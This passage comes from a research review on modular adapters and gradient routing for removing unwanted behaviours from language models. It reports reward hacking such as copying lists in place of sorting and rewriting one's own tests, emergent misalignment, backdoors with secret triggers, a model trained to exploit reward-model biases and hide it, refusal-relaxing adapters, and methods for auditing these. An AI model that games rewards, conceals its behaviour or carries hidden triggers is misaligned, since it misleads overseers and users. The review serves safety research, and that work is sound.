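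GRAFT also fails when a task makes hacking too attractive. In one sorting task, the hack is to copy the list without sorting it. Half of the prompts didn't reward copying, and in the standard version these prompts also specified an output format. When Ward and colleagues removed the format instruction, the model copied the list every time, even when copying earned nothing extra, so training had no sorted lists to reinforce. GRAFT could not change this because it keeps the faulty reward. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

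Anchor training may also be hard to arrange, because it requires related tasks that developers know are free of hacks. Without it, GRAFT worked about as well in Countdown, but performance fell almost to zero in two of the six small tasks and below the original model's in a third.

The reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules as monitors. A large developer would more plausibly use a language model, and Ward and colleagues don't know whether GRAFT works as well with one. They also picked tasks on which penalties were sure to backfire, so their results don't show how often that happens in ordinary training. The tasks required only one response each, while many of the hacks that worry developers happen over long sequences of actions. The experiments varied how many hacks the monitor missed, but not how many honest attempts it wrongly flagged. Too many false flags could train the skill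 itself into the forget adapter.

Ward and colleagues suggest using some monitors for penalties and others for routing. A reliable monitor could set a penalty, while a weaker one, whose blind spots a model might exploit, would only direct the updates.

### Inoculation prompting

GRAFT's forget adapter learns the unwanted behaviour during training, but developers can also supply the behaviour from the start and remove it at the end. The simplest way is inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues used in their experiment with an instruction to speak Spanish. *Inoculation Adapters* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation prompting during production reinforcement learning reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%.

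An inoculation prompt works only if the model can follow it. A safety-trained model may refuse to produce hate speech on request, a model without instruction training follows prompts unreliably, and no model can display a skill it hasn't yet learned. In reinforcement learning, the prompt can also lead the model to try more of the unwanted strategies.

Another problem is that the model may learn to misbehave only when its input resembles the inoculation prompt used in training. That prompt is later removed, but users can still write something similar, even when they are forbidding the behaviour. For example, "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" shares nearly all its words with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and prompts of this kind can bring the misbehaviour back.

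### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation adapter is a LoRA adapter used in place of the prompt. In one example from *Inoculation Adapters*, developers want Qwen2.5-7B to learn to answer in French from a dataset of French answers that also give dangerous advice about extreme sports, without the emergent misalignment that such advice tends to cause. They first train an adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations whose answers a model has rewritten to be flagrantly misaligned. They then freeze this inoculation adapter and train a new task adapter alongside it on the French sports advice. Finally, they discard the inoculation adapter and keep the task adapter.

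The model already behaves badly during the second stage, so the task adapter has less misbehaviour to learn from the sports data. In most of the paper's experiments, attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the error at the start of task training. In the French example, it reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model kept a similar level of French.

The strongest demonstration concerns a skill rather than a value. The training answers were in French, with every letter shifted along the alphabet. The shift was 7 places for a word's first letter, 8 for the second and so on up to 20 for the fourteenth, then returned to zero. For example, "oui" became "vcr".

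The developers trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on text in which every French word was encoded with a cipher, and wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't write in the cipher when told to. When they instead used an inoculation adapter that had learned the cipher from other text, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

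A plain inoculation adapter also suppresses some of what developers want the model to learn. Models trained with one kept less of the wanted trait than models trained with inoculation prompting or preventative steering. One likely reason is that the task adapter learns the wanted trait while the inoculation adapter is attached, and comes to depend partly on that adapter.

Two variants add gates to reduce this loss. For an input x, a gated inoculation adapter contributes:

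B(g(x) ⊙ Ax)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and g(x) holds one number between 0 and 1 for each of the adapter's directions. If Ax is 4 along some direction, a gate of 0.25 reduces it to 1. The gates start at 0.5 and learn thirty times as fast as the task adapter so that they can settle first. The second variant, the complementary-gated inoculation adapter, also gates the task adapter, with complementary weights.

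The researchers compared all three versions with other methods in nine setups, using models from five families and unwanted traits that included sycophancy, hate speech and emergent misalignment. On average, the plain version suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait better. The complementary-gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning, but suppressed the unwanted trait only about as well as preventative steering. Its answers were also less coherent than the other two versions' answers.

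The size of the advantage is uncertain because the confidence intervals on these averages are wide and results varied greatly between setups. The researchers also chose three of the nine setups because inoculation prompts fail there, which lowers the average for prompting.

The controls give better evidence that the adapter's content matters. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter that carried an unrelated trait helped in several setups, but much less than one that carried the unwanted trait. Matching the adapter's training data to the task brought no clear benefit, so developers could perhaps train one inoculation adapter and reuse it for many tasks.

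### Hidden triggers

The researchers searched for hidden triggers in three setups where inoculation prompting was known to create them. They tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Models trained with inoculation prompting misbehaved in response to many of these. The researchers detected no new triggers from the plain inoculation adapter. The gated version added a few weak ones, and the complementary-gated version added several clear ones, though these were weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

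An automated search gave similar results for the plain and gated versions. An AI auditor held twenty conversations with each model, and the researchers then tested every model on the most harmful prompts from all the conversations. These prompts didn't significantly raise misalignment above the original model's level. The researchers call this weak evidence, since there could be a trigger that neither search tried.

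A model that learns to misbehave only when an adapter is attached may have fewer triggers than one that learns to misbehave only when an instruction is present. A user can write something like the instruction, but an ordinary user can't attach the adapter. However, the gated versions still had triggers, so deleting the adapter doesn't guarantee that users can't trigger the misbehaviour.

### Routing without labels

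Both GRAFT and inoculation adapters depend on identified examples of the unwanted behaviour. Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent blog post that describes an attempt to use steering vectors instead of labels from the training run. Its author worked with Qwen3-4B and programming problems with a loophole that let the model define the function that tested its own answer. The author computed a "hacking vector", the average difference in activations between hacked and honest solutions, from about twenty pairs.

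The author first planned to use this vector in place of a monitor, routing attempts that pointed along it. In an early test this eliminated hacking, but so did a vector built from the difference between vampires and werewolves. To save time, the author had inserted ready-made hacks from another source into the training data, and almost any meaningful direction separated those from the model's own attempts. Once all the attempts came from the model, none of the vectors identified hacks precisely enough to be useful.

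The second plan dropped the routing. The author started one half of a LoRA adapter along the hacking vector and the other half against it, trained both on all the data, and then deleted the half that started towards hacking. The author expected hacking to develop mainly in that half because it already pointed that way. The hacking rate fell from 52.9% before the deletion to 19.5% after it, a relative drop of about 63%.

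The vector may not have caused much of this drop. In a control with the signs reversed, the final model hacked at a rate of 22%, only slightly more than the 19.5% without the reversal, and solved 15% of the problems instead of 17.2%. Deleting either half of what an adapter has learned may reduce hacking. Using LoRA may also have hurt the results, since Ward and colleagues had trouble keeping two LoRA adapters distinct.

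### What developers must know in advance

The methods differ most usefully in what they require developers to know about a behaviour before they can remove it.

| Method | What developers need |
|---|---|
| Reward penalty | A monitor that catches every form the model might find |
| GRAFT | A monitor that catches some forms, and usually related tasks without hacks |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the behaviour that the model will act on |
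| Preventative steering | Contrasting examples from which to compute a vector |
| Inoculation adapter | Training examples of the behaviour, on any subject |
| Steering-vector starting points | A few contrasting pairs of solutions |

GRAFT requires the least foresight about examples, because the model produces them and the monitor only has to detect some. This suits reinforcement learning, where a model may find hacks that nobody would have anticipated. An inoculation adapter suits a trait that developers can describe and demonstrate, such as sycophancy. However, the experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* all used imitation. In reinforcement learning, an attached adapter might lead the model to try more bad strategies, as inoculation prompts can.

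All of these methods rely on the known examples resembling the unknown ones. In some of the small tasks, deleting GRAFT's forget adapter also removed hacks that the monitor never flagged, but in the swapped addition task, much of the hacking remained. A developer who could see only the monitor's flags might not have been able to tell which outcome they had.

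## Can value components be switched, swapped and combined?

Developers delete GRAFT's forget adapter once, at the end of training. A switchable component is harder to build, because the model has to work with the component on, with it off, and with other components on at the same time. The modular network by Roland and colleagues is the strongest evidence that this is possible, although its components hold knowledge rather than values.

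### Switchable knowledge

Roland and colleagues call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each MLP layer has a large core that is always on and a small module of extra neurons for each special subject. The operator chooses which modules are on, and the layer adds their outputs together. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which weights learn from it:

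| Training text | Parts switched on | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, sometimes with one random module | Everything switched on |
| Labelled special subject | Core and that subject's module | The module every time, the rest of the network only some of the time |
| Unlabelled | Core and all modules | Everything |

Attaching a random module during some general batches trains the network to handle ordinary text whichever module is attached. If the rest of the network learns from special subjects more often, the model gets better at those subjects, but more of that knowledge remains when the operator switches a module off.

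The results are compute ratios, defined as one minus the compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues used for Selective Gradient Masking. A ratio of 0.6 for virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

The first experiment trained a 26-million-parameter model on two million children's stories, with modules for four of the 48 topics. It compared this approach with three others. Data filtering trains a separate model for each combination of topics. The second method adds LoRA adapters to a model trained only on the other 44 topics. The third, MaxEnt, is meant to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

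| Method | Other topics | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM removed about as much as filtering did: its ratio for a removed topic was 0.77, and a model that had never read a story about aliens scored 0.78. Both ratios are high because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English. Retraining on a few stories almost completely reversed MaxEnt's removal. LoRA's lower scores for removed topics may partly reflect a weaker model, since it also did worse on the other topics.

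The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and more realistic data, with 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM, LoRA and filtering gave similar results on general text, on the subjects that were kept and on those that were removed. GRAM produced five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

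GRAM had a large advantage when half the labels were missing. Its compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Those two methods treated unlabelled virology as general text and so trained the shared weights on it. However, the missing labels were random, and Roland and colleagues list harder kinds of labelling error as an open problem.

They also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. But in absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. They trained only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's score for the subject it kept was far from the trend.

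### Combining modules

Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 configurations. GRAM performed the same on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. LoRA got worse in every category when Roland and colleagues added all four adapters together. These results compare one module with all four, so it is an extrapolation to say that every pair and triple would also combine without losing performance.

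GRAM's success here is surprising because, with fully labelled data, training never switches on more than one module at a time. Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation. Exposure to general text can't fully explain the difference, because the LoRA adapters also trained partly on it. Another possible explanation is that GRAM's core keeps learning alongside the modules and adjusts to them, while the model beneath a LoRA adapter is frozen.

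An operator can also turn a module partly on. Raising its strength from zero to one gradually restored the subject without affecting general performance.

All of these results measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to instruction-tune a GRAM model, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied it to its production models. Instruction tuning matters especially for values because developers usually teach refusals at that stage. This tuning could strengthen or undo the separation between modules.

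### Adapters for values and communities

Most attempts to make values switchable start from a finished chat model and train adapters for it. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) trains one adapter for each of the 19 values in Shalom Schwartz's widely used psychological theory, such as security, achievement and tradition. Each adapter learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one that expresses the value strongly and one that doesn't.

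A questionnaire measures how much each value matters to a user, relative to that user's average. For each request, a language model rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this rating by the user's score for that value. Suppose a user scores 1.0 for security, 0.8 for achievement and 0.9 for caring for friends, and asks whether to leave a steady job to start a company. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 0, the products are 1.0, 0.4 and 0. The system targets security and achievement, and ignores caring for friends even though the user rates it highly.

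Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested 152 profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. Selecting the relevant values worked better than giving the model the user's whole profile or demographic details. Combining adapters with a prompt that named the selected values worked best, so the adapters alone did not account for the best results. Self-enhancement values were the hardest to strengthen.

Other systems represent communities. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes OpinionGPT, which has eleven adapters for political, geographic, gender and age groups and lets the user choose a perspective. In *CuMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a router that reads the request and a description of the user, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", then blends two of eight adapters. They worry that a single set of weights averages conflicting views. If half of a population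 answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, the average is 3, which nobody chose.

With Llama 3.1 8B, CuMA correctly predicted 50.5% of people's answers to the World Values Survey, compared with 45.3% for full fine-tuning. But the router determines what each adapter learns during training, so adapters need not correspond to particular communities. CuMA adapts to different users, but it may not contain a "Thai" or "Buddhist" component that someone could inspect or switch off.

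### Merging four values

In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained values separately, merged them, and tested each stage. They started with 36,000 pairs of answers that annotators had rated from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They assigned each pair to the value on which the preferred answer led by the most points, so a pair with a lead of one point for honesty and three for helpfulness went to helpfulness. Balancing the groups left about 22,000 pairs, and they trained one adapter on each group.

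They then merged the adapters weight by weight, keeping only the largest fifth of each adapter's changes. When some adapters raised a weight and others lowered it, the merge used the direction with the larger total change. It averaged the changes in that direction, counting an adapter's change up to twice as much if it matched an estimate of what would improve that adapter's own value. Finally, they trained the merged adapter further on preferred answers while pulling its predictions towards the combined predictions of the four original adapters.

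The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5 7B. The first column averages five benchmarks, and the others show individual tests of three of the values.

| Version | Average | Instructions | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.2 | 39.7 | 49.2 | 33.7 |
| Merged adapters, no further training | 35.7 | 20.0 | 52.5 | 36.5 |
| Merged adapters, further training | 49.0 | 39.9 | 72.1 | 43.3 |
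| Simple average of the adapters | 46.4 | 34.9 | 67.2 | 45.0 |
| One adapter for all four values | 46.0 | 36.4 | 72.1 | 43.0 |

Merging alone made the model worse than it was with no adapter. Its win rate on a test of open-ended requests fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. Simply averaging the adapters did not cause this collapse, so the problem was the more elaborate merging rule, not combining adapters in itself. Ordinary preference training repaired most of the damage, raising the average to 46.4% even without the pull towards the original adapters.

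Training the values separately raised the overall score from 46.0% to 49.0% but did not improve the honesty score. The honesty test has only 61 questions, so even the five-point gap between the full method and the simple average is only about three questions. For every method that used the training data, that data also included some truthfulness questions.

The four values weren't in much conflict either. Kim and Lee measured the weight changes that would improve each value in the original model, and these had an average cosine similarity of 0.51. Adapters for honesty and flattery would be a harder test. The result is also a single adapter with a fixed blend, and the honesty part can't be subtracted once further training has changed the adapter as a whole.

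### Mixing characters at run time

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, keep their adapters separate and mix them for each request. They trained four for Qwen3 4B: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. A router chooses at most one adapter for voice and one for length, based on the request.

When the system combines two adapters, it also subtracts some of their opposites. For a choice with strength λ, the chosen adapter gets a weight of 1/4 + λ/2 and its opposite gets 1/4 − λ/2. With λ = 1 for both choices, a warm and concise answer uses weights of 0.75 each for the warm and concise adapters and −0.25 each for the impersonal and thorough ones.

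The table shows how often a judge model preferred the mixture to one of its parts alone. Ties count as half, so 50% means no difference. The results cover the 222 of 247 two-part requests for which the router chose correctly.

| Requested style | Against the voice adapter | Against the length adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and concise | 89% | 72% |
| Warm and thorough | 81% | 47% |
| Impersonal and concise | 51% | 53% |
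| Impersonal and thorough | 66% | 63% |

Mixing two adapters clearly beat using either one alone for two of the four styles. Shen and colleagues tuned the strengths separately for each pair, which worked better than adding or averaging the adapters. Four pairs are easy to tune, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of adapters. The system won 61.7% of comparisons with a version that used the same router to choose written instructions instead of adapters, so a prompt can also do much of what the adapters do.

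In a separate tutoring experiment, simulated students changed their preferred teaching style partway through a lesson. The router could switch adapters only after a student's next reply, yet 76.7% of replies contained no complaint, compared with 79.2% for a version that knew about the change in advance. Swapping characters during a conversation therefore works reasonably well. *Fusian* (2026) proposes a method for blending adapters so that users can set the strength of a personality trait, such as extraversion, as a number.

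There is still little evidence that values can be switched. Warmth and brevity are matters of style, and most of these systems rely on other models to judge success. None of the experiments switches off a value component and shows that the model then matches one that never learned that value, as GRAM does for virology.

### Why adapters interfere

Developers usually train each adapter on the original model with no other adapter attached, so training doesn't correct errors that appear only when adapters are combined.

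Neither adding nor averaging is always the right way to combine separately trained adapters. Suppose a layer outputs 2 on some prompt, a good answer needs it to output 5, and an honesty adapter and a helpfulness adapter each learn to add 3. Adding both adapters gives 8, while averaging them gives the correct 5. But if honesty requires adding (4, 0) to a pair of activations and helpfulness requires adding (0, 4), then the sum, (4, 4), is correct, and the average, (2, 2), supplies only half of each change.

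Even perpendicular changes can interfere, because the network isn't linear. Suppose one adapter moves the activations from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and another moves them to (0, 4). A neuron in the next layer that activates only when the two values add up to more than 6 stays inactive with either adapter alone but activates at (4, 4), when both are applied, so neither adapter's training would have revealed the interference. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) reports that keeping the adapters' updates strictly perpendicular didn't keep their meanings separate in practice. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) attributes another side effect, the return of hidden reasoning traces in a model's output, to conflicts in the final layers.

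Merging adapters can cause a large loss of skill. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), a plain merge of four adapters for Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming from 62.8% to 44.5%. Two gentler merging methods kept mathematics accuracy close to its original level. Constraining the adapters during training can also help. In *HiP-LoRA* (2026), limiting how much adapters could change the base model's strongest directions cut the average loss after merging from 13.8 points to 4.7. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) instead selects and merges adapters for each input, rather than using one blend for every task.

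### Does merging make a model less safe?

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged an ordinary mathematics adapter into three chat models, using four methods and five strengths. They gave each model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 48% of the requests before merging. This rose to between 51% and 65% after merging with either the mathematics adapter or a version of the model without refusals, with little difference between the two.

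In the other two models, the choice of what to merge mattered much more. The version without refusals raised the rate from 20% to as high as 61% in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 17% to as high as 54% in Llama 3.1 8B. The mathematics adapter lowered it to as little as 9% in Qwen and 7% in Llama, but Ma and colleagues found that this apparent improvement came mostly from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. The effect of merging seems to depend heavily on the starting model, so a developer can't call an adapter safe to merge without saying what it will be merged with.

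Adapters for professional subjects can also lack safety training. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, trained adapters for subjects such as medicine and law on seven base models. With these adapters, the models complied with 69.8% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% when the adapters' training data included safety examples. This shows that users can assume little about the safety of an adapter trained by someone else. It doesn't measure damage from merging, because the base models didn't refuse harmful requests to begin with.

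Arazzi and colleagues also compared the changes that would turn each unsafe adapter into its safe counterpart. These changes pointed in almost unrelated directions for different subjects. A single safety adapter might therefore not repair every subject adapter, though directions that look unrelated in the weights can still have similar effects, as the two misalignment directions in Qwen2.5-14B did.

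Two safety components can also interfere with each other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma 3 1B to rate medical requests on a four-level harm scale and another to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the two. Both copies were full fine-tunes rather than adapters.

| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
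|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-rating copy | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal copy | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged, four methods | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% | 72.9–81.0% |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but rated harm less accurately than random guessing, which would score 25%. Someone who checked only refusal rates would have thought the merge had worked. The two updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't directly oppose each other. But the refusal update was four to five times as large as the other in each layer, partly because it came from about 29 times as much data.

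When Choudhary and colleagues gave both copies the same amount of data, three merging methods still lost nearly all ability to rate harm. The fourth recovered 20.0% accuracy but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. Different amounts of data therefore can't explain the whole failure. The experiment used one small model and gave both copies equal weight in every merge, so a different weighting might preserve more of both abilities.

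### Who chooses the active component?

Users choose the component in OpinionGPT, while Shen and colleagues' router selects it based on the conversation. In *Palette* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026), the provider keeps adapters that relax refusals in particular professional fields and loads one only after checking a user's credentials. However, relaxing refusals in one field can also reduce them in another. Allowing chemistry questions in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the refusal rate for biology questions from 93.3% to 75.2%.

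The case for giving different users different components is strongest for personal advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that many such questions have no single correct answer, so a model that treats everyone alike imposes one set of priorities. They sampled 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot conversations and found a conflict between values in 25% of those asking for personal advice. For example, someone who values security and someone who values achievement could reasonably want different advice about leaving a steady job.

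Choosing a component based on someone's nationality or religion is harder to defend, because people in the same group disagree. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) treats a community's values as a starting point that the system should revise, and says these values should not override what the user has expressed. Letting users choose avoids guessing their values, but it requires them to understand what each component does.

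The argument for common limits is that a user's choice of adapter can harm other people. Someone who chooses an adapter that makes career advice more cautious bears most of the consequences, but an adapter that makes a model willing to help with a poisoning endangers someone else, and it would appeal most to the users who should least have it. Sun and colleagues make a similar division, treating safety as a matter of consensus and applying cultural variation only where several answers can be valid.

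People disagree about where that division lies. Communities differ over whether a model should mock a religion, explain how to use illegal drugs more safely or discuss assisted dying, and one group may see a rule on these topics as a safety rule while another sees it as a cultural preference. Whoever decides which components to offer settles many of these questions before a user or router chooses among the components.

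Limits meant to apply under every setting, such as refusals, also have to hold whichever adapters are on. Keeping refusals in the part of the model that is always on doesn't guarantee this, because adapters change the layers that produce them. With Poole and Jahanbakhsh's 19 value adapters, there are 190 ways to switch on one or two, and a provider could test refusals under each. If users could switch on any combination, there would be 524,288 settings, without counting different adapter strengths.

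## Do separate components make a model easier to audit?

A provider can't test 524,288 combinations of adapters one by one, so it would have to learn something about each adapter separately through auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviours in a model. Auditors can compare a model with and without a component, read the component's weights, or attach a component of their own that makes the model easier to question.

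Anyone who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two versions, and can subtract one set of weights from the other to read what changed, even without a separate component. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the challenge of telling which features of a fine-tuned model come from the fine-tuning. An adapter makes this easier. If developers trained it on a frozen model, everything that changes when they detach it comes from the adapter.

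### Comparing a model with and without a component

The simplest comparison auditors can make is between a model's behaviour with and without a component, such as how often it hacks with and without GRAFT's forget adapter. This only works if they already know what to test for. Model diffing methods compare two versions of a model without starting from a hypothesis about what changed.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, then translated the result into words. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the text was unrelated to finance. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned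 model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned, and the model then wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke.

They gave these results to an investigating agent, a language model that could also ask both versions of the model five questions. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with fifty questions.

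However, these fine-tunes were unusually easy to read because every training example was about the same subject, so the model could lower its error by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, the agents no longer scored above 2 out of 5 on average. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Value components may also be easy to read when their training is narrow, as with an adapter trained only on refusals. An adapter trained on a realistic mixture would probably be harder to read.

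*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that works better on mixed data and needs only the models' outputs. At each position in a sample of ordinary text, the method subtracts the original model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score. It records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then finds which tokens it recorded most often across all positions. If fine-tuning raises the score for "chocolate" even in sentences about trains, the training data probably involved chocolate.

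They tried Diff Mining on a reward-model sycophant, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, and several of the top tokens were forms of "AI", a clue to the biases' common theme. The results depended on the choice of text. For example, words for colours, which related to a bias about answers in Spanish, surfaced with Spanish or multilingual text.

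Kocher and colleagues already had a list of biases and matched the tokens to it. An auditor without the list would see the word "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, and still have to work out that the model avoids one feature of that language.

A comparison can also find real differences but miss the important ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on a Gemma model that had been trained to assume its users were female. Neither method detected this assumption. Both found that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect of the fine-tuning. Other apparent differences aren't real. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy example with known features in which a difference between models appeared at one setting of the comparison tool and disappeared at another.

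Control models help to show whether an auditing method has found a harmful behaviour or just something else the model learned. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several diffing methods on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger near the top of its list for some of the backdoored models, but ranked it just as high for the control, so it was detecting what the model had learned to read, whether or not that was harmful. No method worked in every case. The best one, which translates weight differences into words, put a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

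### Reading a component's weights

A component with few weights isn't necessarily easy to interpret. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) asked a language model to review fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. Some copies had a backdoor that made the code they wrote contact the wrong web host. For each copy, the reviewer read a one-page list, generated by a script, of the tokens that the weight changes affected most, and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

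| Fine-tunes | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with the backdoor | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Adapters, with the backdoor | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

When judging models by their weights, the reviewer wrongly flagged only 7 of 320 clean full fine-tunes, but it missed every backdoored adapter. Comparing the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks worked far better for adapters, even though none of the tasks contained the trigger.

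*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports a similar failure. Given the weights of a harmless adapter and a backdoored one, the model Astra picked out the backdoored one in 30 of 64 attempts, where guessing would give about 32. It never identified the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

The weights may still contain evidence of a backdoor. In *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), a classifier separated backdoored adapters from clean ones without error in three model families, including adapters it had not seen before. But such a classifier has to be trained on labelled adapters, and its output doesn't describe what an adapter does. All three of these studies concern backdoors rather than values.

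### GRASP and the strongest direction

An auditor might not have labelled examples or know which trait to look for. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case, GRASP, which takes the strongest direction in a LoRA update as a candidate for an unwanted trait.

The idea depends on how people collect training data. Suppose every example of insecure code comes from someone pretending to be a malicious programmer. The code varies, with database flaws in one example and exposed passwords in another, but every example has the same malicious character. Fine-tuning then pushes the weights in many directions to learn the task, and repeatedly in the same direction to learn the character.

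GRASP makes three assumptions:

- The trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, though more strongly in some than in others.
- The task is varied, so its effect is spread roughly evenly over many directions.
- On average, the trait's push is much stronger than the task's.

Let s be the average strength of the trait's push, m the strength of the task's, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. The overlap between the strongest direction and the trait's true direction is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. Apart from a noise term that shrinks as the dataset grows:

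overlap ≥ 1 − 2m/(s√r)

If the trait is five times as strong as the task and the task uses 16 directions, the overlap is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9. If the trait and task are equally strong and the task uses four directions, the bound is 1 − 2/2 = 0, which doesn't guarantee any overlap.

The assumption about strength is the most doubtful. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a model already expects to write code but doesn't expect all of it to come from a malicious character, so the character produces larger updates. They point out that the same insecure code causes no emergent misalignment when the data presents it as educational. This shows that the character matters, but it doesn't measure the size of the updates it produces. They also found one direction that stood out in all three datasets, though this can't show that the direction carries the trait.

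Better evidence comes from what happens when they block it. They fine-tune an adapter normally, record its strongest direction in each matrix, and discard the adapter. They then train a new one, removing that direction from every gradient. If u and v are the output and input parts of the direction, a gradient g becomes:

g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

If g is diag(4, 1, 1) and the first axis is the recorded direction, g becomes diag(0, 1, 1). The original model still uses that direction as it did before, but the new adapter can't add to that use. The table compares GRASP with ordinary fine-tuning. In the first row, the task score is the percentage of code with the intended flaws, and in the other rows it is a mark out of 5.

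| Training data | Trait measured | Ordinary | GRASP | Task, ordinary | Task, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Right-leaning answers | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 | 0.99 |

GRASP reduced the trait in all three cases without much loss on the task. However, both financial fine-tunes scored worse for financial content than the original model, which scored 1.69, so that reduction is less impressive than it looks. In the insecure code experiment, a direction computed from labelled examples worked less well than GRASP's. Misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but was 3.3% after two, while with GRASP's direction it stayed at zero.

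GRASP's main limitation for auditing is that every update has a strongest direction, whether or not the model has learned anything bad. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the top directions had the most effect on mathematics as well as on harmfulness, so an auditor has to work out what the direction does and whether it is unwanted. GRASP would also probably miss a trait that appears in only a few training examples, because its average effect on the update would be weak. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly satisfied their assumptions, which an auditor with an unfamiliar adapter couldn't do.

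### Introspection adapters

An auditor can also attach a component that makes the model describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune many copies of one model, each with a known behaviour. For example, one copy plays down fire risks, and another adds mistakes whenever a user asks it to fix spelling. Their main results used about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B.

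They then train a single introspection adapter on all of these copies. If W is an original matrix, Δᵢ the update that gives copy i its behaviour, and A the introspection adapter's update, the copy runs with:

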